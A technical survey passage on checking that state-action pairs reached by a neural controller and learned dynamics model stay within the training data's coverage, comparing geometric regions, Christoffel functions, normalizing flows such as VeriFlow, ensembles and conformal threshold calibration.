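Another option is to divide the space into equal cells and count a cell as covered if it contains at least one sample. A single pass through the samples finds the covered cells, and there are never more of them than samples. A verifier lists the cells that the reachable set touches and checks that each is covered. It doesn't need to search for where to split the reachable set, because the grid fixes the boundaries. However, a wide reachable set in many dimensions can touch a huge number of cells.

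A cell counts as covered even if its only sample is in a corner, so points in the region can be up to one cell diagonal from the nearest sample. Requiring several samples per cell makes such large distances less likely but leaves more gaps in the region where data are sparse.

The table compares the shapes on the L, assuming the samples are dense enough to leave no gaps. The cells are 0.3 wide and start at (0, 0), so they don't line up with the far edges of the data.

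| Region around the L | Area | Share without data | Greatest distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box, or smallest zonotope | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Convex hull | 3.5 | 14% | 0.5 |
| Smallest ellipse | 5.19 | 42% | 0.6 |
| Balls of radius 0.1 | 3.83 | 22% | 0.1 |
| Occupied cells of side 0.3 | 3.6 | 17% | 0.22 |

The hull is the best of these by area, but it reaches half a unit into the notch, while the balls add only a thin rim around the data. If a model's error grows with distance from the data, the empty space in the rim is safer than the empty space in the notch. The balls can also shrink as more data arrive, but more data from the L will not bring the hull's area below 3.5.

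Cells of unequal size need more care, because a cell that contains data can also include a large empty area. Yang and colleagues partition the bounding box of their working zone by repeatedly halving the longest side. They keep a cut only if it raises the entropy of the samples, a measure of how evenly the samples spread over the cells, by more than a threshold. On the L, the first cut puts two thirds of the samples in the left half and one third in the right. The next cut of the right half would separate the full lower square from the empty upper one, but all the samples in that half lie on one side of the cut, so the entropy doesn't change and the algorithm discards the cut. The missing corner stays in a cell that contains data, so dropping unoccupied cells would not remove it. This doesn't harm the method's purpose of simplifying a learned model into transitions between cells, but it makes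 the cells unsuitable as a covered region.

Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, train a separate small network for each cell of the state space or group of merged cells. When a set of states straddles several of these regions, they cut it along the boundaries, pass each piece through its own network and combine the results. A verifier using a grid-based containment test could cut the reachable set in the same way and stop if any piece landed in a cell without data. They don't need that check because they assume adequate data throughout the working zone.

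### Regions bounded by a polynomial

The *empirical Christoffel function* provides a region with a curved boundary that can bend inwards, enclose holes or fall into several parts. Devonport and colleagues use it to estimate reachable sets from simulated end states, and the same calculation works on training pairs. Choose a degree d, and let v(z) be the list of all products of the coordinates of z up to that degree; for a pair (x, u) and degree 1, the list is 1, x, u. Average the matrix v(z)v(z)ᵀ over the samples to get M. Then compute

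C(z) = v(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(z)

and let α be the largest value of C at any sample. The region is the set of points where C(z) ≤ α, so it contains every sample by construction. (Strictly, C is the inverse of the Christoffel function.)

*Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains why C separates data from empty space. Among all polynomials of degree d that equal 1 at a point z, the smallest average square over the data is 1/C(z). If z lies away from the data, a polynomial can equal 1 at z and stay near zero on all the data, so this average is tiny and C(z) is large. But if z lies among the data, the polynomial can't drop to zero fast enough to be small on the data near z, so C(z) stays moderate.

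For data spread evenly over the rectangle in the running example, degree 1 gives

C(x, u) = 1 + 3x² + 18.75u².

The largest value of C on the data is 7, at the corners. The region where C is at most 7 is the same ellipse that led to the false two-step proof. Degree 1 always gives an ellipsoid, though not always the smallest one containing the data. On the L, the degree-1 ellipsoid has an area of 6.39.

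Higher degrees can follow the data much more closely. When Devonport and colleagues applied degree 10 to the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system with two state variables, the region followed the irregular outline of the samples and left out a hole inside them. Computing it took 156,626 samples and 39 minutes on a laptop, or 41 seconds on a 96-core cloud machine. The number of samples and the computing time rise quickly with the number of coordinates, because the list v(z) gets longer. For a simulated quadrotor at degree 4, using all six state variables required 2,009,600 samples and 77 minutes on the laptop, while using only horizontal position and altitude required 32,292 samples and 78 seconds.

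They choose these sample sizes to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the region contains at least 95% of the distribution that produced the samples. The Duffing region did far better, missing only about 1 in 50,000 fresh samples. But the guarantee limits only how much of the data the region leaves out, not how much empty space it includes, which can make a proof of containment false. Devonport and colleagues point out that the whole space would satisfy the same condition, and they rely on keeping α as low as the samples allow to limit the region's volume.

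In *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023) measured how much empty space their estimated regions included. The true set was four separate squares, and they counted how often points drawn from a larger surrounding square fell in the estimated region but outside the true set. With 10,000 samples, the false-positive rate was 49.5% at polynomial degree 6, 39.5% at degree 10, 11.7% at degree 15 and 7.2% at degree 18. All four regions had the same guarantee of missing at most about 0.2% of the distribution, so the guarantee doesn't show that the degree-6 region wrongly accepts half of the empty space. The shape of the data also affects the error, since four separate squares are hard to fit with a smooth polynomial.

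Tebjou and colleagues also doubt the proof by Devonport and colleagues, and restate its theorem as a conjecture, because the same samples determine both the polynomial and the level α. This doesn't seem to invalidate the proof, which relies on a bound from learning theory meant to hold for all regions of a given polynomial degree at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. Tebjou and colleagues avoid the issue by setting α on held-out samples, which also makes the guarantee independent of the degree and the number of coordinates.

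Devonport, Yang and colleagues later derived a second bound in *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (2021). It cuts the number of samples required for the Duffing example from 70,307 to 11,000, for a region that has to contain 90% of the distribution. They also replaced the polynomials with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points. The kernel version can take more flexible shapes, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row per sample, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples. It took 506 seconds on the Duffing example, compared with 13 for the polynomial method, though approximations can reduce this. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) keeps the polynomial region, with α at its maximum over the training samples, and gives it a newer probabilistic guarantee.

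To prove that a reachable set lies inside a Christoffel region, a verifier has to show that C stays at or below α on the whole set. Checking many points isn't enough, since C could exceed α between them. At degree 1, C is quadratic and the ellipsoid test applies. At higher degrees, the verifier can bound C with interval arithmetic, which replaces each coordinate by its range. Large terms of opposite sign then no longer cancel and the bound becomes loose, so the verifier has to split the reachable set into small pieces here too.

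### Testing pairs rather than states

With a fixed controller, every reachable state comes with exactly one action, so the set to test is the controller's graph over the reachable states:

{ (x, π(x)) : x in R_t },

where π(x) is the action that the controller picks at x. In the running example, with reachable states in [−0.7, 0.7], the graph is a bent line. A verifier that bounds states and actions separately tests the whole rectangle around that line. This is harmless when the data fill a rectangle, because [−0.7, 0.7] × [−0.4, 0.4] fits inside D.

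The check fails when the recordings came from runs under the same controller, because the data then lie on the bent line. Let D be the union of balls of radius 0.1 around those data. The line lies inside D, but the rectangle has corners 0.78 away from the nearest data, so it does not. Cutting the states into ten strips of width 0.14 fixes this. The action changes by at most 0.14 over each strip, so the state-action pairs lie in a small rectangle that fits inside one ball centred on the line.

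A verifier can avoid some of this splitting by keeping the link between state and action. If the controller is linear, u = Kx + k, a zonotope of states with generators g becomes a zonotope of state-action pairs with generators (g, Kg), which represents the controller's graph exactly. A ReLU controller is piecewise linear, so its graph over a polytope consists of finitely many flat pieces, although a large network can have a great many. The graph in the running example has three.

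Data recorded under a single controller also cause problems for the polynomial method. Tebjou and colleagues note that M has an inverse unless some polynomial of the chosen degree is zero on all the data. On the bent line, (u + x)(u − 0.4)(u + 0.4) is always zero, so from degree 3 onwards M has no inverse and C is undefined. Devonport and colleagues add a small positive number to the diagonal of M, which makes M invertible. C then becomes very large at pairs away from the line, as it should, because there are no data there.

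Balls in the joint space depend on the choice of units, because the distance between two pairs combines, for example, a difference in metres with a difference in newtons. Measuring force in millinewtons would put the same two pairs much farther apart and change which pairs D covers. An engineer therefore has to rescale the coordinates before choosing r, ideally so that equal distances correspond to similar changes in the model's error.

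While a planner is still choosing actions, a predicted next state has no action paired with it yet. Knuth and colleagues provisionally accept the state if at least one action would put the pair in their eroded region, the part of D at least ε from its edge. Once the planner picks an action for that state, it tests the actual pair and looks for a different action if the pair fails.

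## How is a density or novelty check written into the verification problem?

Geometric regions get harder to fit and check as the number of coordinates grows. A learned detector can be more compact, because it scores state-action pairs with a network whose size doesn't grow with the number of training samples. The score may be a density or the output of a *novelty detector*, which is any function that rates how different a pair is from the training data. In both cases, the verifier has to analyze the scoring function as well as the controller and the dynamics model.

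### Generating covered pairs or testing reached ones

In *generator form*, a network G turns each point z of a simple set Z, such as a cube, into a state-action pair. The covered region is everything G can produce:

D = { G(z) : z in Z }.

The coordinates of z are called *latent variables*. In *test form*, a function s scores a pair, and the region contains the pairs whose score stays below a threshold τ:

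D = { (x, u) : s(x, u) ≤ τ }.

For a density estimator, s can be the negative log density. A zonotope is in generator form, with a cube as Z and an affine map as G. The convex hull can be written in generator form, as all weighted averages of the samples, or in test form, as a list of faces.

The generator form suits the initial set. The verifier propagates Z through G and then through the closed loop, so every initial state it considers is covered by construction. If G produces only states, the controller's first action must still be checked for coverage.

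The generator form fails at later steps because the loop determines which pairs occur. The verifier would have to show that for every reached pair there is some z with G(z) equal to that pair, but the usual solvers can only determine whether a point satisfying given conditions exists. Keeping only the reached pairs that G can produce would not help, because this is the cutting procedure again and discards departures from the training data.

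Test form turns the obligation into a question that a solver can answer: is there a start from which the pair at step t scores above τ? If not, the model's trajectories can't depart at step t. In the running example, the score

s(x, u) = max(|x| − 1, |u| − 0.4)

with τ = 0 describes D exactly. For starts in [−1, 1], the solver can return 0.95, whose next state of 1.025 scores 0.025. For starts in [−0.7, 0.7], it proves that no such start exists.

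In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give a general method, which is to pair the network under verification with a "specification network" and pass both to the solver Marabou as one query. In their example, if a stop-sign detector answers yes, the driving network must brake. They name anomaly detection and recognition of the data distribution as other uses. The stop-sign detector is in the "if" part of the property. A coverage detector placed there would make the proof assume that the trajectory stays inside the training data. Proving that it does requires putting the detector in the "then" part. They also advise training the specification network on different data from the network under verification, so that the two don't share errors. This advice can't be fully followed for a coverage detector, because it has to describe the data used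 to train the dynamics model.

Engineers who optimize over learned models use similar constraints. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) confines the search to the hull of the data, or to a union of hulls around clusters, because optimal solutions often lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) also suggests a one-class classifier or a penalty on the distance to the training points. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) writes the restriction as an added constraint, x ∈ V, where V is the validity domain. Forbidding uncovered inputs does no harm in optimization, where the goal is to find an input that somebody will then use, but in a verifier the same constraint would cut those inputs out of the check.

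### Proofs through a generator

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues introduced the first method to build a learned data distribution into verification in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), according to the survey *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each input to a few latent variables and a decoder network rebuilds the input from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution. They then discard the encoder and attach the decoder to the front of the network being verified, so that a verifier searches over latent variables instead of pixels.

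Verifiers need a bounded input set, but a Gaussian is unbounded. A ball of radius c would be a natural choice but needs a quadratic constraint, so Toledo and colleagues use the cube [−c, c]^d, where d is the number of latent variables. They say that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent variable. With 512 latent variables, the number in their largest models, the cube still contains about 99.97% of the distribution. A ball of radius 5 contains almost none of it, because a 512-dimensional Gaussian sample typically lies about 22.6 from the centre.

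Activation functions can also cause trouble, because many verifiers accept only ReLU units. Most image generators end in a sigmoid or tanh layer, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Toledo and colleagues therefore built a small decoder whose last layer replaces the sigmoid with clip(0.25a + 0.5, 0, 1), which takes two ReLU units per output. Because the clip function is part of the decoder, the proof needs no separate bound on its difference from a sigmoid.

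They tested 20 properties of a small clothing classifier, running each tool five times on each property. Without the decoder, none of their three verifiers could prove anything. With a decoder that had two latent variables and c = 3, the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems. On a drone-steering network with more than 475,000 neurons, they only searched for counterexamples because the verifiers didn't scale.

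A generator with two latent variables can produce only a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. That surface is enough to find realistic counterexamples, but it would make a poor initial set for a machine, because the machine's real starting state will almost never lie exactly on it. The generator would need at least as many latent variables as the state has coordinates, or the verifier would have to thicken the surface until it contained the recorded starting states. Toledo and colleagues want further study of whether the generator is faithful to the data before anyone relies on such proofs.

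### Scores that a piecewise-linear solver can handle

Marabou and similar solvers accept linear constraints and ReLU units. A unit y = ReLU(a) is a choice between two linear cases: either a ≥ 0 and y = a, or a ≤ 0 and y = 0. Mixed-integer solvers make this choice with a variable δ that is 0 or 1. If a lies between −M and M, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ a + M(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = a, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. Absolute values and maxima need one ReLU each, since |a| = 2ReLU(a) − a and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A solver can therefore exactly handle any score built from linear maps, absolute values, maxima and minima. Its running time depends largely on how many settings of the δ variables it has to explore.

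Write v for the pair (x, u) and v⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th training pair. The nearest-neighbour distance in the maximum norm is

s(v) = minᵢ maxⱼ |vⱼ − vⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|,

where j runs over the coordinates. With this norm, the ball of radius r around each sample is a box. A departure means that v lies outside every box, so for each sample the solver must pick one of the box's 2n faces for v to lie beyond, where n is the number of coordinates. For the 9,000 two-dimensional training states of Knuth and colleagues, that makes 9,000 four-way choices at every step. Most of them are trivial. If the whole reachable set lies beyond one face of a sample's box, the solver can drop that sample. Euclidean distance would turn the boxes into round balls and bring in squares.

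An autoencoder gives a score whose size doesn't depend on the number of samples. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) describes the standard test, which flags an input when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, and warns that this error is not a likelihood. For an autoencoder A made of ReLU units, the sum of absolute errors is piecewise linear:

s(v) = Σⱼ |vⱼ − Aⱼ(v)|.

The Euclidean error is not, but it never exceeds this sum, so a proof that the sum stays below τ also covers a detector that uses the Euclidean error.

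We can build such a network by hand for the running example by letting A clip x to [−1, 1] and u to [−0.4, 0.4]. The error is then zero on D and positive elsewhere, and at the pair (1.025, −0.4) it is 0.025. With τ = 0.1, the test would accept every pair on the model's trajectory from 0.95, which settles at 1.1, so verification would again produce the false proof. The check therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the detector, and choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

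Another common score is the disagreement within an ensemble. An engineer trains K dynamics models on the same data from different random starting weights, in the hope that they agree where the data pin them down and differ elsewhere. The score is the largest difference between any two predictions:

s(x, u) = max over k, l and j of |gₖⱼ(x, u) − gₗⱼ(x, u)|.

*Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (2021) writes ensembles of ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs, using constraints like those above. A departure needs only one model's prediction to exceed another's by more than τ in one coordinate, so a verifier can check each ordered pair of models and each coordinate separately. With five models and six state coordinates, that makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 queries, each with a single linear inequality for the score. Using the variance of the predictions as the score would reintroduce squared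 terms.

Suppose an ensemble pairs the clipped model g from the running example with a model that continues the straight line, 1.5x + u. The two agree on all the data. Outside the data, they differ by 1.5(|x| − 1), which is 0.0375 at the first departure, so the solver finds it. If every model in the ensemble had flattened at the same place, the disagreement score would be zero everywhere, which is one way a detector can miss a departure without any sign of uncertainty.

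### Densities with curves in them

A Gaussian mixture models the data as K bell-shaped clusters. The logarithm of its density is

log Σₖ wₖ exp(−½ (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (v − μₖ)),

where μₖ and Σₖ are the centre and covariance matrix of cluster k, and wₖ is its weight including the normalizing constant. The squares, exponentials and logarithm all lie outside piecewise-linear arithmetic. Abu Zaid and colleagues name dReal as a solver that accepts such formulas, but describe this class of solver as slower.

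The alternative is to bound the density from below. The logarithm of a sum of K positive terms is at least the logarithm of the largest term, and exceeds it by at most log K. The verifier can therefore prove that the density is high enough by proving that one term is, which means that the pair lies in one of K ellipsoids. With five clusters, this understates the density by at most a factor of five, so the verifier may reject some covered pairs but won't accept any uncovered ones. Curved functions inside a network can be treated similarly. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each one with a piecewise-affine function and a known bound on the error, so solvers for ReLU networks can handle them. The test must then be stricter to allow for the error.

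A *normalizing flow* has the same difficulty. It is an invertible network F that turns samples from a simple base distribution, normally a Gaussian, into samples that resemble the data. The density at v depends on the latent point z = F⁻¹(v) and on how much F stretches space there:

log density(v) = log b(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where b is the base density and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. Many flows use *affine coupling* layers, which split the coordinates into two groups, leave the first unchanged and transform the second:

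y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ · exp(a(z₁)) + m(z₁).

Here a and m are ordinary networks, and the product is taken coordinate by coordinate. Even if both networks use only ReLU units, the exponential and the product are nonlinear, and the Gaussian base adds a sum of squares. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) notes that the image anomaly detectors FastFlow, CFlow and U-Flow all use affine coupling, and tests versions with additive coupling instead.

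### How VeriFlow makes a density piecewise linear

VeriFlow, the flow that Abu Zaid and colleagues designed for verifiers, removes each source of curvature in turn. It drops the exponential factor, which leaves *additive coupling*:

y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁).

The inverse only needs a subtraction, z₂ = y₂ − m(y₁), so running the flow backwards takes as much computation as running it forwards. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine in both directions. The layer's Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 for any m.

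Additive coupling alone preserves volume and leaves half the coordinates unchanged, so VeriFlow alternates it with *LU layers*, which compute LUz + c for a fixed offset c. L is a lower-triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, and U is an upper-triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. The layer can mix all coordinates, and its determinant is constant, equal to the product of U's diagonal entries. The parameter count grows with the square of the number of coordinates, which is awkward for large images but hardly matters for a machine with a dozen states and actions.

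The determinant of the whole flow is then constant too, so the stretching term only shifts the log density by a fixed amount. This leaves the base distribution. VeriFlow can use a Laplacian, whose density falls off exponentially with the sum of absolute values:

log b(z) = −Σⱼ |zⱼ| − d log 2.

This is piecewise linear, and so is the log density of the data. The pairs whose density exceeds a given level are exactly those whose latent point lies in the *L1 ball*

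Σⱼ |zⱼ| ≤ r.

In two dimensions, this ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees. We choose the radius r so that a fraction q of Laplacian samples have Σ|zⱼ| at most r, which gives the densest region that holds a fraction q of the modelled distribution. A variational autoencoder does not let us control the region's probability in this way.

VeriFlow works in both forms because it is invertible. In generator form, z starts in the L1 ball and runs forwards through the flow. The ball can be described without case distinctions by adding a helper variable hⱼ for each coordinate, with the constraints hⱼ ≥ zⱼ, hⱼ ≥ −zⱼ and Σhⱼ ≤ r. In test form, the verifier runs a reached pair backwards through the flow to get z and checks Σ|zⱼ| against r. To search for a pair whose z lies outside the ball, where Σ|zⱼ| > r, the solver has to consider the sign of each zⱼ, because that region is not convex.

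A single coupling layer can describe recordings made under the controller in the running example with a little random noise added to its actions. Let

x = z₁, u = 0.1z₂ − clip(z₁, −0.4, 0.4).

The clip is the additive network m, and the factor 0.1 comes from scaling the second coordinate. Inverting the flow gives z₁ = x and z₂ = 10(u + clip(x, −0.4, 0.4)), so for r = 1 the test is

|x| + 10 |u + clip(x, −0.4, 0.4)| ≤ 1.

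The first state-action pair on the trajectory from 0.95 scores 0.95 and passes, but the next pair, (1.025, −0.4), scores 1.025 and fails. The pair (0.9, 0.4) scores 8.9 and also fails, although it would pass if the state and action were checked separately.

In high dimensions, the L1 ball includes points that are very unlike typical samples. With 100 latent coordinates, as for images of 10 by 10 pixels, Laplacian samples have an average Σ|zⱼ| of 100, and the ball that holds the densest 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78. At a corner of this ball, one coordinate is 78 and the rest are zero, whereas the largest coordinate in a typical sample is only about 5. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to pick their counterexamples from such extreme points, and that the resulting images often look unlike the data even though they belong to the "top 1%". They had more success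 with a base distribution in which Σ|zⱼ| doesn't grow with the dimension.

### What the VeriFlow tests measured

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each handwritten digit on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Each flow had three additive coupling layers. They joined the flow for the digit 0 to classifiers with 1 to 15 layers and tried to prove that every image from part of the top 1% density set is classified as 0. They used only part of the set because their second verifier, ERAN, needs a zonotope as its starting set, and the L1 ball is not a zonotope in three or more dimensions. (The smallest cube around the ball is no substitute in high dimensions, since its volume is d! times as large, or 24 times for four coordinates.)

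Marabou treats the problem as a logical formula, whereas ERAN propagates a zonotope through the layers, over-approximating each layer's output. Both finished within seconds at every depth, and their running times grew linearly, but Marabou was up to 70 times slower. The gap was much wider for larger input sets, and Marabou reached its 200-second timeout on one that ERAN handled within 20 milliseconds. Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's preliminary bounds determine most ReLU choices when the set is small but too few when it is large.

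These tests verify an image classifier, which maps one input to one output, rather than a closed loop. They also cover only part of a set that holds 1% of the modelled distribution. A covered region for a dynamics model would have to include nearly all the data, so its latent ball would be larger, and Marabou slowed down on larger input sets. However, a pair from a small machine has far fewer than 100 coordinates.

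### Unrolling the controller, the model and the detector

To check the pair at step t, a solver needs t copies of the dynamics model, t + 1 copies of the controller and at least one copy of the detector. Suppose the controller has 100 ReLU units, the dynamics model 200 and the detector 200. A single query covering the pairs at steps 0 to 9 contains 10 controllers, 9 models and 10 detectors, or 4,800 units. Each unit whose sign is not fixed in advance can double the number of cases.

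Checking the steps one at a time keeps the queries smaller. The query for step 9 has 3,000 units because it needs only one detector, since earlier queries have ruled out a departure before step 9. An ensemble of five would replace the detector with five more dynamics models at the step being checked, or with two if the verifier compares only two models at a time. The model error bound ε also enlarges the query, because each step must add an unknown error of up to ε to every state coordinate. For a machine with six state coordinates, this adds 54 input variables over nine steps.

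Computing and testing a reachable set after each step avoids this growth, but the slack then builds up from step to step.

Loose bounds on the detector can make the verifier report a departure even when every pair is covered. In the running example, the starts in [−0.7, 0.7] lead to states in [−0.65, 0.65], where the hand-built autoencoder reproduces its input perfectly. Interval arithmetic bounds x and its reconstruction separately, placing both in [−0.65, 0.65], so the bound on their difference is 1.3. With a threshold of 0.05, the verifier would have to cut the interval into 26 pieces to bring the state's share of the error down to the threshold, and each additional coordinate multiplies the number of pieces. Ensembles have the same problem, since when a verifier bounds two identical models separately, the bound on their disagreement is the full width of their output range.

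A method that tracks how the reconstruction depends on x does much better here. On [−0.65, 0.65], neither ReLU unit in the clip changes sign, so the method finds that the reconstruction equals x and the error is zero. But a trained detector has many units that do change sign within the set, and a verifier has to approximate each of them. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) notes that this approximation error accumulates layer by layer in large denoising networks, which is a problem for using a diffusion model as a detector. Shen and Chou report the same accumulation when a tool works forwards through a network and treats each layer independently. CROWN works backwards from the output and often gives much tighter bounds.

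When solvers such as Marabou report a trajectory that leaves the training data, they return its starting state. An engineer can simulate the model from that state to check whether the score exceeds the threshold. ERAN and similar tools return no counterexample, so their false alarms look the same as real ones.

### Closed-loop use so far

A brief search of work up to October 2026 found no proof that applies a density or novelty test to every state-action pair reached under a learned dynamics model. Published tools can verify such a model in a loop with a neural controller, but they don't test whether the training data covers the pairs the loop reaches. VeriFlow and the method of Toledo and colleagues address coverage, but only outside a loop.

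In closed-loop verification, generators are used to replace a camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a network to produce the image an aircraft's camera might see from a given position on a taxiway, with latent variables for other sources of variation. Combining this network with the image-based controller gives a controller that takes the state directly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this replacement the state of the art. Generator form is valid at every step because each image is a new input from the surroundings, so restricting the images doesn't remove any reachable states. The guarantee depends on how well the generator covers plausible images, so the 2021 paper measures that coverage separately.

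*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) shows how unrolling affects such proofs. It assumes known dynamics and combines several steps of the generator, controller and dynamics into one network. For an emergency braking system, the possible distances and speeds were divided into 10,000 cells, 3,463 of which were found unsafe by simulation. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, because the method rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after each step. A car moves so little in a twentieth of a second that this rounding alone extended the set to a collision. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more than three steps took too long.

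A slower controller was easier to verify. When Cai and colleagues reduced the control rate from 20 to 5 decisions a second, they found 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because the verifier rounded less often over the same stretch of driving. All these proofs keep each of the generator's four latent variables within 0.01 of zero. They expect wider ranges to need further improvements in scalability.

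## How is the cut-off between covered and uncovered chosen?

A detector gives every state-action pair a score, and an engineer must choose the threshold τ above which a pair counts as uncovered. Geometric regions require the same kind of choice, such as the radius of the balls. The data narrow the options but don't determine a single cut-off, because a finite sample never shows exactly where the training-data support ends.

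Suppose a drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each run of meeting a violent gust, which takes it into states it never visits otherwise. The chance that none of 10,000 independent runs meets a gust is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the recordings look just like those of a drone that never meets gusts, even though the gust states are in the first drone's support but not the second's.

A region that holds little probability can still be large, or far from everything else. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, work out how many samples it takes to recover a region to within a distance r. They rule out the hardest cases by assuming that the region has no thin spikes and that the sampling density never falls below a positive minimum. Even then, for every estimation method there is some region that it gets wrong by more than r, with probability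 above δ, if the number of samples is below

(R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ × ln(1/(2δ)).

Here n is the number of coordinates and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. The formula is their bound with the time horizon shrunk to zero. For states reached after a time T, the bound grows by a factor of up to e^(nLT), where L limits how fast neighbouring states separate. For r = R/20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 115 samples with two coordinates, 1.15 million with six and 1.15 trillion with twelve.

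### Too loose and too strict

In the running example, suppose the engineer puts the edge of D at |x| = c instead of 1, keeps the same range of actions and still assumes that the model has no error on D. With c = 0.6, the verifier can prove safety for every horizon only from starts up to 0.6, although the true system is safe from every start up to 0.8. Any c from 0.8 to just below 1.1 gives the right answer, because the model's trajectories from beyond 0.8 climb to 1.1 and leave D. At c = 1.1 these trajectories stay in D, so the verifier accepts every start up to 1.1, even though the true system fails from all those beyond 0.8.

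Raising c from 0.8 to 1.09 does not change the result, so the engineer gets no warning that raising it slightly further will make the proof false.

### Calibrating on held-out data

A common rule is to fix the share of familiar data that the detector may reject. The engineer holds some recordings out of the detector's training data, scores them and sets τ at, say, the 95th percentile of their scores. The recordings have to be held out because detectors usually score the data they were fitted to lower than fresh data from the same source.

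*Conformal prediction* turns this rule into a guarantee for finite samples. It needs the scores to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The engineer chooses the share α of familiar data that the detector may reject, sorts the N held-out scores and sets τ to the k-th smallest, where

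k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new familiar score is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 positions among the held-out ones. It is therefore at most τ with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, k is 96, whereas the 95th score would guarantee only 95/101, or 94.1%. With fewer than 19 scores, k exceeds N, and no finite threshold achieves the guarantee.

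The probability is over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new score, so a particular threshold can accept a smaller share of familiar data than 1 − α. If the threshold is set from 30 held-out scores with α = 0.1, there is a 4% chance that it accepts less than 80% of familiar data.

### Why a whole trajectory counts as one sample

The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Suppose that one run in ten is windy and that every step in wind scores higher than any step in calm air. An engineer calibrates on ten runs of 100 steps each and treats them as 1,000 samples, although they provide only ten observations of whether a run is windy. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is. In that case τ is set at the 95th percentile of the calm scores, and the detector rejects every step of every windy run as well as 5% of the calm steps.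 In total, it rejects 14.5% of familiar steps instead of 5%.

Giving each run a single score avoids having to treat its steps as independent. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) note in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* that whole trajectories can be independent draws even though the points within each one are not. If a run's score is the largest score of any of its steps, then with probability at least 1 − α, every step of a new run scores at most the cut-off τ. A proof of containment needs a guarantee that covers all steps together. Accepting each step with probability 95% would not be enough, because if the steps were independent, only about 8% of 50-step runs would pass at every step.

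Taking the largest score also reduces the amount of data needed. Hashemi and his co-authors calibrate the prediction errors of a model for a quadcopter with 12 state coordinates over 100 steps, so each trajectory has 1,200 errors. An earlier method calibrated each error separately and added up the failure probabilities, so it would have needed at least 24 million samples for 99.99% confidence. With one score per trajectory, about 10,000 trajectories are enough.

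### The threshold in UNISafe

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrate a detector inside UNISafe, a filter that overrides a robot's actions when they look dangerous. A network compresses the robot's camera images, and a learned dynamics model uses the result to predict what comes next. The detector's score is the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, minus the predictors' estimate of the part due to random noise.

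Calibration first finds, for each held-out trajectory, the score that 95% of its transitions stay at or below. It then sorts these scores over all the trajectories and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off τ. The simulated-car experiment used 500 trajectories and α = 0.05, which makes k = 476. This guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, at least 95% of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same distribution score at most τ.

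They also considered using each trajectory's largest score, but report that this tends to make the threshold too loose, because a single noisy score can set the value for a whole run. Under the two-level rule, a familiar trajectory of 100 steps may have five transitions above τ and still satisfy the guarantee, but a verifier that requires every pair to be covered would reject it. Using the largest score avoids these rejections but lets more unfamiliar transitions through.

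Like the guarantee for Christoffel regions, neither version limits how many unfamiliar pairs get accepted, because calibration uses only familiar data. A useless detector that gives every pair the same score would satisfy both versions.

Seo and his co-authors argue that a score above τ reliably marks a transition as unfamiliar, because familiar transitions rarely score so high. This doesn't follow unless unfamiliar transitions are common enough. If 10 transitions in 1,000 are unfamiliar and the detector flags all of them, along with 5% of the other 990, about five in six flagged transitions are familiar.

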